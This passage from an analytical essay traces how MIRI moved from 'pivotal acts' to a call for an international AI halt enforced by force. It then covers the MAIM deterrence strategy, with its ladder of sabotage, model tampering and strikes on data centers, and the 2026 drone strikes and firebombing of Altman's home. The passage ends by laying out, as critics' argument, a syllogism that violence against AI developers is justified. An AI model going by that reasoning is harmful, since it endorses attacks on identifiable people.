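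MIRI put the same point to newcomers in *The Problem*. It kept the premise that had led to the idea of pivotal acts, that a careful project that stops does nothing to hold back careless ones. But it denied that the right people need to build superintelligence before the wrong people do. MIRI wrote that whoever builds an artificial superintelligence (ASI) does not thereby have it; "rather, the ASI has you". It argued that nobody could safely use a superintelligence with the wrong goals for any complex real-world task, and melting the world's GPUs is such a task.

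The purpose of a pivotal act also remained after the term fell out of use. In the January update, MIRI hoped that humanity might take on a "megaproject squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period". People on the forums had used "acute risk period" for what a pivotal act is supposed to end. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to use the time gained from a halt to make people smarter, so that those people could solve alignment later. Arbital had listed human enhancement and running scanned brains as software among its candidates for pivotal acts, and now they were work to do during a halt. One reader replied that raising human intelligence would take decades to generations and could never keep up with AI, and concluded that this was a reason to slow AI down.

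There is little sign that Critch persuaded MIRI, although his criticism came at the right time to have had an influence. An international halt does look more like his pivotal process than like one team melting GPUs. But Yudkowsky argued against him in June 2022, and in the update MIRI gave neither of Critch's main reasons, that a unilateral plan would frighten rivals into racing and that it would need staff willing to break the law. The commenter who brought up pivotal acts came closest to the first of these, saying that warning governments about bad people with AI would encourage them to race.

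MIRI's account of why it dropped the term deserves some suspicion, because an organization that had done so out of embarrassment would have reason not to admit it. Its conduct supports the account, though. The idea of airstrikes had drawn nearly all the criticism and pivotal acts almost none, so a group retreating from bad publicity would have dropped airstrikes first, but Yudkowsky and Soares included them in their book.

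### Blunt about extinction, quieter about force

MIRI's communications manager reported in May 2024 that several people had advised the organization to be more diplomatic, stay within the Overton window, and build up credibility without risking it by being weird. MIRI declined. The manager thought that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that a tactful message could not bring about measures as drastic as MIRI wanted. The manager also wrote that many people at other organizations agreed with MIRI in private but gave a watered-down version in public, leaving room for someone to be candid.

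"We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it," the manager wrote. In 2021 Yudkowsky had used the GPU-melting example more cautiously, to discuss acts outside the window without endorsing any of them. MIRI no longer needed a stand-in once it was asking openly for what it wanted, which may be another reason the example dropped out of its public writing.

The advice to be diplomatic extended, in a sense, to Yudkowsky himself. MIRI decided not to invest in making him more famous and wanted someone else as its spokesperson. It attributed this to already being short of his time and energy, not to the TIME article.

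MIRI did not name the organizations that had watered down their message, and nobody can check what those organizations' staff believed in private, but their public language was certainly milder. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories named the same danger as Yudkowsky but proposed no remedy, and the company heads kept building AI. The licensing plans that reached Congress that year also stopped well short of a ban.

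Milder language about AI risk sometimes reflects real disagreement rather than a softened message. In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of the book in Asterisk, Collier explained that most people who work on AI safety disagree with MIRI. Many expect AI to improve over a period of years, with several competing systems and many chances to catch one misbehaving. To them, MIRI's position means abandoning useful research for policies that no government could carry out, and that would wreck the world economy if one did. People who believe this would have no reason to call for a halt even if the TIME article had never been published.

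No safety organization seems to have published a messaging guide or post that warned against repeating the airstrike line. One would expect such a warning if the line had made other groups change their wording. The worries people posted under the January update were about MIRI's certainty. One reader feared that everyone calling for a pause would be "tainted by association" if MIRI turned out to be wrong about how hard alignment is. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in a footnote. She expected more from technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI laboratories than from philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

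MIRI was less blunt about enforcement than about extinction. In the January update, it sent readers to the LessWrong copy of the TIME article, with Yudkowsky's addenda, for the details of an agreement "with actual teeth". In its communications strategy, it promised the "full unvarnished message" but did not mention force, and neither did *The Problem*. That essay includes the MIRI leadership's estimate that the chance of extinction without drastic action is above 90%, but does not cover what would happen to a country that refused to stop. Any plan for a worldwide halt has to address that question, and Yudkowsky had insisted in 2023 on answering it openly. MIRI may have been franker with officials, since it noted in its recap of 2024 that some of its work required discretion.

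MIRI's mildest new term was "off switch," meaning the systems and legal powers governments would need to shut down advanced AI projects if they ever decided to. States would have to identify the developers, track the hardware and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored, secure sites. MIRI hoped the off switch would win more support than a ban because it would also help in smaller emergencies, such as bots spreading false information during an epidemic.

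The term "off switch" did appeal to at least one reader who had doubts about the ban. Bayesian Investor, in *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), strongly agreed with making the off switch the near-term priority but somewhat disagreed with a long halt. That blogger was already sympathetic, so the example shows only that the term can help people who fear AI find agreement despite their differences. The name also makes the policy sound smaller than it is. Governments with an off switch would know where the large clusters were and be able to close them, which is much of the power that made the GPU-melting example alarming. However, the power would belong to states, and people could argue about its rules in advance.

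### The book and the draft treaty

The communications strategy had included plans for "a short, powerful book". In the book, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier pointed out that the largest training runs used tens of thousands. Yudkowsky and Soares also wanted to make it illegal to publish research into more efficient AI techniques.

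Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* quotes a proposal for an international coalition to destroy rogue data centers through "cyberattacks or sabotage". The proposal did not rule out bombs, and it called for states to act even at the risk of nuclear war, "because datacenters can kill more people than nuclear weapons". The substance had hardly changed since the TIME article, but the new wording included less violent means alongside bombs and gave the reason for risking nuclear war together with the demand.

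The draft treaty is more careful than either. MIRI admitted that its staff were not policymakers and did not know international law well, and offered the text as an illustration. The treaty would cap unmonitored computing at 16 Nvidia H100 chips, twice the limit in the book. MIRI chose a cap that ordinary people would almost never break by accident but that would make it hard to train a dangerous AI across many small clusters. A new International Superintelligence Agency would run inspections. States outside the treaty would lose access to advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, which would put pressure on those states before anyone used force.

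MIRI's *Article XII*, "Protective Actions", covers the use of force. It allows a state party, as a last resort, to take "necessary and proportionate" actions to prevent the development of superintelligence when there is credible evidence that someone is developing it or is about to. The article does not use the word "airstrike". Like the TIME article, it covers states that have not joined, and it uses the word "violation" for their conduct even though they never accepted the rules.

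The legal basis is self-defense under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. The coalition Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 would have needed the same basis. Article 51 concerns states that have come under armed attack, and lawyers dispute how far it permits striking first. MIRI argued that superintelligence would arrive so fast and do so much damage that states may have to defend themselves before an attack. That argument still depends on the forecast of extinction.

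A definition elsewhere in the draft makes the problem worse by stating that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without the agency's approval "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A country outside the treaty that trained a large model to discover drugs could therefore count as trying to build superintelligence, and would have to prove otherwise to states that had already decided they might attack. The requirement of credible evidence offers some protection, but evidence of a large unapproved training run might satisfy it. Because the article allows a single state party to act, one government might also make that judgment alone in an emergency, whereas the 2023 proposal had at least imagined a coalition.

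MIRI supplied historical precedents for most articles. It cited the international protocol against lasers designed to blind people as a precedent for banning a technology before it exists, but conceded that the protocol does not stop anyone from testing such lasers. It also conceded that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had failed to stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons, and wrote that even one superintelligence built by a non-signatory would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

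Skeptics took this point further in online arguments about the book. They said the great powers agreed to limit nuclear weapons only after building enough to destroy one another, whereas this treaty would have them give up the most valuable technology in sight before any of them has it. Defenders answered that a leader who believed the forecast would gain nothing by cheating, and that data centers are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Skeptics replied that large underground facilities exist, and that many improvements in AI now come from adjusting existing models, which takes little computing power and could be harder to detect than the original training run.

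By the end of the year, MIRI's governance team was working on how to "effectively halt the development of superintelligence", as MIRI (2025) put it in a fundraising post. The team was only beginning to move from broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the necessary chips, to specifics like the treaty.

### What reviewers made of the strikes

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, expected readers to take *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a call to ban AI and bomb data centers. He preferred that governments have the option of slowing AI down. In the discussion under *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he had GPT-5 Pro, an AI model, summarize the book's argument and then what readers would think it argued. In the first summary, governments would resort to "neutralizing" rogue data centers if necessary,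 and in the second they were prepared to "sabotage or bomb" them. A language model's guess is weak evidence about readers, but the reviews show what some of them took away.

Several reviewers barely discussed how the shutdown would be enforced. The New York Times (2025) profile of Yudkowsky, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom*, put the shutdown in its headline and opened with his estimate that the reporter had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Arc described the demand as a "worldwide indefinite ban on frontier AI research" and quoted Soares, who compared the situation to a car heading for a cliff. Adam Becker's review in The Atlantic was titled "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". Karpf, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, called Becker's review scathing and thought the book deserved it.

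In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kraus described the treaty and chip monitoring but not the strikes, which is surprising because its readers would have been well placed to judge them. Kraus concentrated on whether the forecast was right. The most important objection was that humans might use AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that an AI able to make such discoveries would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus found it hard to rule out a system capable enough to have useful ideas and still aligned enough not to kill anyone. MIRI had given up on pivotal acts over a similar question, since a pivotal act also needs an AI that is strong enough to help and safe enough to use.

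Collier, too, ignored the bombs and attacked the "draconian chip monitoring proposals". Collier argued that these rules make sense only if a single AI will leap suddenly from below human ability to far above it. In this view, if progress is more gradual, people will get more than one chance to learn from mistakes, and such tight limits are much harder to justify. Yudkowsky denied that his arguments depended on a sudden leap. Collier did not believe him and complained that the book spends only two sentences on the idea.

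In *The end is nigh*, a review in The Spectator, Ball (2025) wrote that the plan for enforcing limits on AI would stand "a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war", which would save AI the trouble of killing everyone. Ball described nuclear powers tracking all AI research and striking any country engaged in it, and doubted that China would accept a US attack on North Korea. The doubt about great powers trusting one another is fair. But the limits apply only to large clusters and to research that makes AI more powerful, and China would help enforce them under the proposed treaty. Ball did not explain why a joint policy would carry such a high risk of war.

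The AI newsletter Transformer was friendlier to the goal. Its *Book Review* found it understandable that people with these beliefs wanted everything shut down, but faulted the authors for describing their policies "in the most shocking way possible". It recommended explaining that all international agreements rest implicitly on the threat of military force. Yudkowsky had argued almost exactly that in his first addendum to the TIME article, but this did not reassure critics at the time.

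Watkins (2025) made the opposite complaint in the New Statesman article *The guru of the AI apocalypse*. Watkins thought the book left out Yudkowsky's worst opinions, with "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time", to make him respectable to people who buy their books at airports. But the strikes Yudkowsky had proposed in TIME were conventional, and the book kept the bombing that Watkins thought it had left out.

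These reviews gave the strikes much less attention than the press had in 2023, when the airstrike was the headline. It is hard to credit the new wording for this, because reviewers had a whole book to choose from, including a long story about an AI that kills everyone, and the proposal was no longer news. Yudkowsky was also still associated with his original statement. A review in The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, said he had defended airstrikes on rogue data centers "in a recent New York Times op-ed", but the article had actually appeared in TIME in 2023.

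## Strikes on data centers as national security strategy, 2025–2026

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, came out on March 5, 2025, six months before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. It also allowed for attacks on data centers. The three men had much better connections in Washington than Yudkowsky and Soares, and hardly anyone called them extremists. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

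### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The paper's best-known idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which rival states threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking AI dominance. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reasoned that a state close to building superintelligence endangers its rivals, because everyone may die if it loses control of the AI, and it may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have reason to wreck the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this has less to gain from racing. The three authors thought the great powers were already drifting into this position. They expected it to hold back superintelligence "without lengthy treaty negotiations", because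 governments only had to recognize the situation they were in.

The paper lists the ways to wreck a project in order of escalation:

1. Intelligence agencies spy on the rival to learn what it is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the model, its training data or the chip factories, so that the finished AI disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack the cooling systems of a data center or the power plants that supply it.
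4. Armed forces attack the data center physically.
5. The conflict spreads to threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote that "kinetic attacks" (strikes with bombs or missiles) "are likely unnecessary", but they still recommended building large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers had done with missile silos, so that a strike would not endanger a city. They also wanted each side to know beforehand how far the other was prepared to escalate.

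They argued that states would break a moratorium that wasn't backed by a threat of force, because militaries want many of the abilities it would forbid. Yudkowsky had made much the same point in his first addendum to the TIME article.

MAIM also bears on pivotal acts. Under MAIM, a group whose AI could melt the world's GPUs would have the kind of lead that rivals are supposed to prevent, so they would try to cripple its data centers while it was still training the AI. The LessWrong reader who pressed Yudkowsky on politics in 2021 had expected the authorities to act against such a team only after it had carried out its plan.

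### How MAIM differs from the TIME article

| | The TIME article, 2023 | MAIM, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who strikes | Countries that have joined a moratorium | Any rival state, on its own judgment |
| For what reason | The AI would probably kill everyone, whoever built it | The rival might lose control of its AI, or use it to dominate the others |
| Under what agreement | A worldwide moratorium, which the target may not have joined | None |
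| In whose vocabulary | That of a man who expects his family to die | That of nuclear strategists, with deterrence and escalation ladders |

The most important difference between MAIM and Yudkowsky's plan is the reasoning behind them. In the TIME article, Yudkowsky had asked states to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests" and called anyone who talked of arms races a fool, whereas MAIM assumes an arms race. MAIM therefore avoids a weakness that Vice had found in Yudkowsky's plan, which needed Washington and Beijing to believe in the danger of extinction. A government that dismisses that danger can still fear a rival with a superintelligence.

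Under MAIM, a state could cripple a rival's AI project and keep building its own, whereas Yudkowsky's coalition would have closed its own large clusters before bombing anyone else's. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, also proposes a more cooperative path. Transformer's *Can we deter a race to superintelligence?* quotes its call for a "slow, multilaterally supervised" approach to superintelligence, with the benefits shared by negotiation. Deterrence might give states time to arrange this, but it does not supply the rules.

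MAIM is also further from lawful force than the TIME proposal was. Yudkowsky's strikes would at least have enforced a treaty, even if the target had never signed it. A commenter on the effective altruism forum's copy of the TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, thought Israel had been right to bomb the Osirak reactor, although the raid was illegal. Someone could defend a strike under MAIM in the same way, but the strike would not be enforcing a treaty. Covert sabotage also lacks the advance warning that Yudkowsky thought lawful force should give, unless states spell out their intentions as the paper recommends.

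### A respectful reception

Most reporters wrote about Schmidt and his warning against a government "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission had proposed the previous November. In Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, Nolan (2025) defined MAIM and mentioned "preventive sabotage", but not bombs. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reported that racing could provoke a preemptive strike from China, which would make the United States the target. Neither article mentioned Yudkowsky or pivotal acts.

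Conservative outlets were just as polite. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War* called the authors "leading AI experts". The Washington Times (2025) hosted Hendrycks on its national security podcast and reported his warning of a technological Cold War. Mainstream coverage got little harsher than the host of a Lawfare podcast calling MAIM a "provocative new concept".

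Officials kept doing what the paper advised against. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that month that the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project" and would win the global AI race. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration about staying ahead of China. No serving official seems to have publicly endorsed or attacked MAIM. The warmest praise came from the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which called the recommendations the boldest and smartest approach yet, but Hendrycks runs the center.

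People who worry about AI risk also took the paper seriously. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, reviewed it in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. He agreed that the imminent arrival of superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone not building it, and that governments needed a realistic plan for that.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

The best criticism concerned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Under mutual assured destruction, a government retaliates after it detects a launch. Under MAIM, it has to act before a rival finishes its AI, so it must judge how close the rival is. RAND Corporation experts cited by Semafor pointed out that states had struggled to learn even how far their rivals' nuclear programs had progressed, and they expected AI software to be harder to monitor. They also doubted that an attacker would find one central site to disable,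 because cloud computing lets developers spread the work over many places.

Even fairly accurate intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose that 10 of every 100 large AI projects are real attempts at superintelligence, and that spies judge each project correctly 90% of the time. They will identify 9 of the 10 real attempts, but they will also wrongly flag 9 of the 90 harmless projects, so half of the resulting attacks would hit harmless projects. A government might accept those odds for a computer worm that spoils a training run, but it should not accept them for missiles fired at a nuclear power.

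*Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. But it warns that if developers learn to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would rest only on the threat of ballistic attack and would be dangerously unstable. This could happen without anyone intending to undermine deterrence, because every AI company wants better security for ordinary reasons.

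Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics in September 2025 with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. States would threaten sabotage anyway, they wrote, and the right stabilizing measures could make those threats less dangerous. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also took the paper largely as a forecast of what great powers will do. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he separated its claims to test each one.

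If the forecast is right, Hendrycks's advice could still be sound even if MAIM is unstable, because the alternative is sabotage without agreed limits. The forecast is convincing about espionage and hacking, which great powers already practice against one another. It is much less convincing about bombing, because nuclear powers have almost always avoided bombing one another's territory, even when badly frightened.

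### Why hardly anyone called it extremism

The reception differed from 2023 partly because Yudkowsky told states to be willing to bomb data centers, while Hendrycks and his co-authors mostly predicted that states would be willing to, and listed bombing near the end, after milder measures. A reporter could describe MAIM fairly accurately without mentioning bombing.

TIME published both essays, so the place of publication doesn't explain why they were received differently. On March 6, 2025, the magazine ran *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* by Hendrycks and Schmidt. The print edition titled it *A Cold War Model for AI*, which placed them in a tradition that most readers regard as grim but respectable.

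The names on the paper probably helped more. Transformer found it especially notable because Schmidt and Wang were outspoken China hawks with considerable influence in Washington. People who suspect AI safety advocates of wanting to hand the future to China could hardly accuse these two of it. Hendrycks was more open to attack. In a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, also titled *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), one commenter accused him of "pretending he's not a doomer", citing his work on SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed. The commenter, who did not address the strikes, also claimed that Hendrycks had once told people at Berkeley to get hazmat suits ready for an AI apocalypse. Someone replied that this was a personal attack and asked for an argument against the paper.

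LessWrong readers argued about the same contrast in discussing the paper. One, who worked in Washington policy circles, was pleased that the paper openly included conventional missile attacks and could not understand why AI policy people avoided the subject. National security officials had long said that they might answer some cyberattacks with bombs. Among such officials, this reader wrote, the embarrassing thing would be to call AI a major threat and then rule out military force.

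Another participant attributed the silence to the mockery Yudkowsky received for the airstrike line, which led others in AI policy to conclude that anyone who raised the subject would look irresponsible. Several people had tried to convince this participant that the line was one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy, and had offered mocking Twitter threads as proof. This account is secondhand, but it is some of the clearest evidence that the 2023 reaction made people in the field more careful. If everyone had seen that reaction, they would not have needed a messaging guide to tell them to avoid the subject.

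A different reader blamed the TIME article itself, seeing it as a cry of despair when officials needed escalation ladders, evidence and some sign that Yudkowsky knew how hard the plan would be. The reader also complained that he had not dealt with how to get an international agreement or track the chips. That is partly unfair, because the article called for both, though it gave few details. The more important complaint was that Yudkowsky was too certain. The reader thought the right strategy would be very different if the chance of disaster were 20% or even 50%.

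The same reader admitted to having worried in 2023 that the article would discredit AI safety as a whole. That worry had faded by 2025, because enough people with good reputations of their own were concerned about the danger of AI, and each group could say it disagreed with the others. This helped Hendrycks, who could propose deterrence in Cold War language partly because outsiders no longer associated the danger with Yudkowsky alone.

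### Iran strikes Amazon, March 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iran bombed data centers during strikes across the Gulf, in response to a US-Israeli attack that had killed its supreme leader. AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026) reported Amazon's statement that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third drone landed close to a facility in Bahrain and damaged it.

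The attacks interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps in the region. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, two of the three groups of data centers in Amazon's Emirates cloud region went offline. Amazon separates these groups so that one can take over when another fails, but the separation did not protect its customers. That slightly weakens one of the RAND objections, although an AI developer could spread a project over a much larger area than a single Gulf state.

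It is less clear how deliberate the strikes were. In Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) reported that Iran's Fars News Agency claimed the Bahrain site was an intended target, struck to identify the part such centers played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. But the drone in Bahrain had only landed near the site, and AFP noted that stray weapons were damaging several Gulf cities. Still, Kahn wrote that people believed these were the first deliberate air attacks on data centers in a war.

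Fars accused the data centers, which were ordinary commercial facilities, of helping an army, and Iran's stated reason for striking them had nothing to do with superintelligence. AI was still involved, because the American military ran some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's model Claude. News organizations had reported that the military used Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets during the attack on Iran. Iran therefore had a reason to bomb a building because of an AI system already running there, whereas the strike imagined in the TIME article was meant to keep a future AI from being built.

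After March, analysts discussed strikes on data centers as a practical defense problem. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said an attacker could shut down a site by knocking out some of its cooling units, without hitting the server halls. He expected more such attacks, including outside the Middle East. Chris McGuire, who had worked on technology policy for Biden's National Security Council, thought data centers in the Gulf might need missile defenses. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* described such sites as costly to hide and often physically vulnerable.

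These events support the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can destroy data centers. They are little evidence of whether a state would dare to attack a nuclear power's data centers on that power's own soil, because the Gulf states have no nuclear weapons and Iran was already at war with the United States. In *Data Center Warfare*, West Point's Modern War Institute observed that most American and Chinese data centers are inside their own countries, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

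### A former official suggests planning for strikes on China

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes assumed, rather than predicted, that AGI was imminent or already existed, and asked how this would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. He recommended, among other things, that officials hold an exercise to work out when and how the United States might keep China from building AGI, and that the country prepare to copy or steal the technology if China built it first.

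Stokes discussed options similar to the steps of MAIM, including spying, sabotage, cyberattack and bombing. In Futurism's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quoted his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and his remark that conventional munitions can destroy data centers. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* also quotes his warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event in early September, he said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps.

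Stokes wanted to stop China from building AGI first, and his recommendations would leave American companies free to carry on, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to stop everyone, beginning with the United States. Loss of control over AI was one of five ways Stokes thought AGI could change the balance of power, alongside economic growth and new weapons. The report weakens its own case for strikes by arguing that building AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, and that turning the technology into power might prove unworkable. If so, a Chinese lead in AGI is a poor reason to risk a nuclear war.

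The press was much harder on Stokes than on Hendrycks. Wilkins introduced the plan as a "brilliant idea" to bomb China's data centers "to smithereens". The German technology site WinFuture called it a crazy proposal in the headline of *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026). William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, said that striking data centers because of how China might use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness". The Chinese-language site 华侨网 (2026) put Hartung's judgment in its headline. It conceded that a think tank's report is not government policy, but argued that open talk of such strikes poisoned relations. The OECD database entry *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) described the recommendation as "widely criticized as reckless", but an AI wrote that summary, so Hartung's words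 are better evidence.

This reception helps explain why MAIM's had been quiet. Stokes had respectable credentials and used the same strategic vocabulary, but he still drew this coverage once reporters had a named country and a plain statement about bombs. Some headlines were as crude as those of 2023. Someone searched CNAS's web page for the word "bombing", did not find it, most likely because the summary there mentions only intervention, and accused the press of making up the quotations. The Futurism article also noted that Yudkowsky had proposed airstrikes on rogue data centers three years earlier.

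Stokes's critics nevertheless made different charges than Yudkowsky's had. They called his idea reckless and likely to start a war, the usual objections to a hawkish plan. They did not call CNAS a cult, trace the idea to a belief in a posthuman future or warn that an unstable reader might act on it. Solana, Andreessen and Torres had each made at least one of those charges against Yudkowsky, who had proposed strikes to enforce a ban that would also bind the countries carrying them out.

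## The attack on Sam Altman's home and the dispute over blame, April 2026

Prosecutors say that a young man who feared extinction by AI attacked Sam Altman's San Francisco home on April 10, 2026, intending to kill him. Nobody died. In 2023 Solana had predicted that talk like Yudkowsky's would get someone killed, and Torres had worried about "lone wolves".

### The criminal case

The U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, threw a firebomb at Altman's home. The fire damaged a gate and hurt nobody. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

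Officers found a document on the suspect, and its first part was headed "Your Last Warning". According to the complaint, he argued in it for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, listed names and addresses, admitted trying to kill Altman and asked others to join him. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* that he also wrote of "our impending extinction". He allegedly added that if he was going to call on others to kill, he must "lead by example".

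A Substack account in his name published six long posts in the preceding months. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes one that blames the race to build AI on "a few insecure men at the top" and praises a "Warrior" who will kill for his ideas. The passages that prosecutors and these reporters quoted are about extinction and the people he held responsible for it, and do not mention a treaty, airstrikes or a pivotal act.

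Federal prosecutors charged the suspect with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. California prosecutors added charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf, to find out whether she had helped him, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026).

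On July 8, a judge set the preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the latest detailed account of the case. Public defender Diamond Ward said the accused man had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which offers treatment instead of prosecution, but Ward was not seeking it at that stage. The law presumes him innocent.

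### Who blamed whom

Sriram Krishnan, an investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote on X two days after the attack that the "doomers" should take a serious look at what they had "helped incite". San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, but did not say whose rhetoric she meant. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported both remarks in *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. Krishnan was reacting to the forecast of extinction, not to the airstrike proposal or to pivotal acts.

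In a blog post on April 10, hours after the attack, Altman connected it with a critical profile of him that The New Yorker had just published, which he called "incendiary". He later withdrew the word, calling it a bad choice after a hard day. In the post, he also wrote that fear about AI was justified, but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He also posted a photograph of his husband and their small child, hoping it would discourage another attacker.

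Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* directed the obvious reply to this request at Altman and his fellow AI executives. Altman had told the Senate that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction. If predicting a catastrophe amounts to incitement, Krishnan's charge applies to them too. But Altman concludes from the danger that careful companies should build the technology, whereas Yudkowsky concludes that somebody has to stop those companies, so his version is more likely to give a frightened listener an enemy.

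PauseAI, a group started in the Netherlands in 2023 that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, said the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. PauseAI called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for" and argued that people who have no peaceful outlet for their fears are more likely to act alone.

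Stop AI, a smaller group that protests at the laboratories, gave a similar account in Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The suspect had joined its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was firmly told yes and stopped posting. Stop AI also had to explain a worse incident from November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to shelter in place because callers reported that Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, was threatening to murder people at its offices. He had allegedly assaulted another leader of the group in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and Stop AI said it had removed him. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organization, said she had earlier expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in their protests.

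Both accounts come from the groups themselves, but they are consistent with each other, and in both the moderators acted appropriately. Neither shows where the suspect got his beliefs, which was the more careful critics' question. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had co-written the 2024 paper on AI "technopanic", told Goldman that Elmore had never advocated violence. She objected that people like Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, which can radicalize young, anxious followers even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. Less careful critics blamed a whole movement for what one defendant was accused of. *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (RealClearMarkets, 2026) describes "the AI doomers" as a group hurling firebombs at chief executives.

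Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI. Covarrubias thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community, but admitted that people can take arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action. Preventing radicalization therefore had to be "an active, ongoing effort". No other response from within the field conceded as much. The concession seems right, because a movement can be blameless for a crime and still be the best placed to notice the next person drifting toward one.

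### The argument from belief to violence

Some critics went beyond psychology and claimed that violence follows logically from the forecast. One essay put the claim in its title, *The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence*. Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The people building superintelligence are going to kill everyone, including your family.
2. Anyone may use force to stop a person who is about to kill the innocent.
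3. Peaceful methods are not stopping them.
4. Violence against AI developers is therefore justified, and anyone who accepts the forecast but stays peaceful is either confused or insincere.

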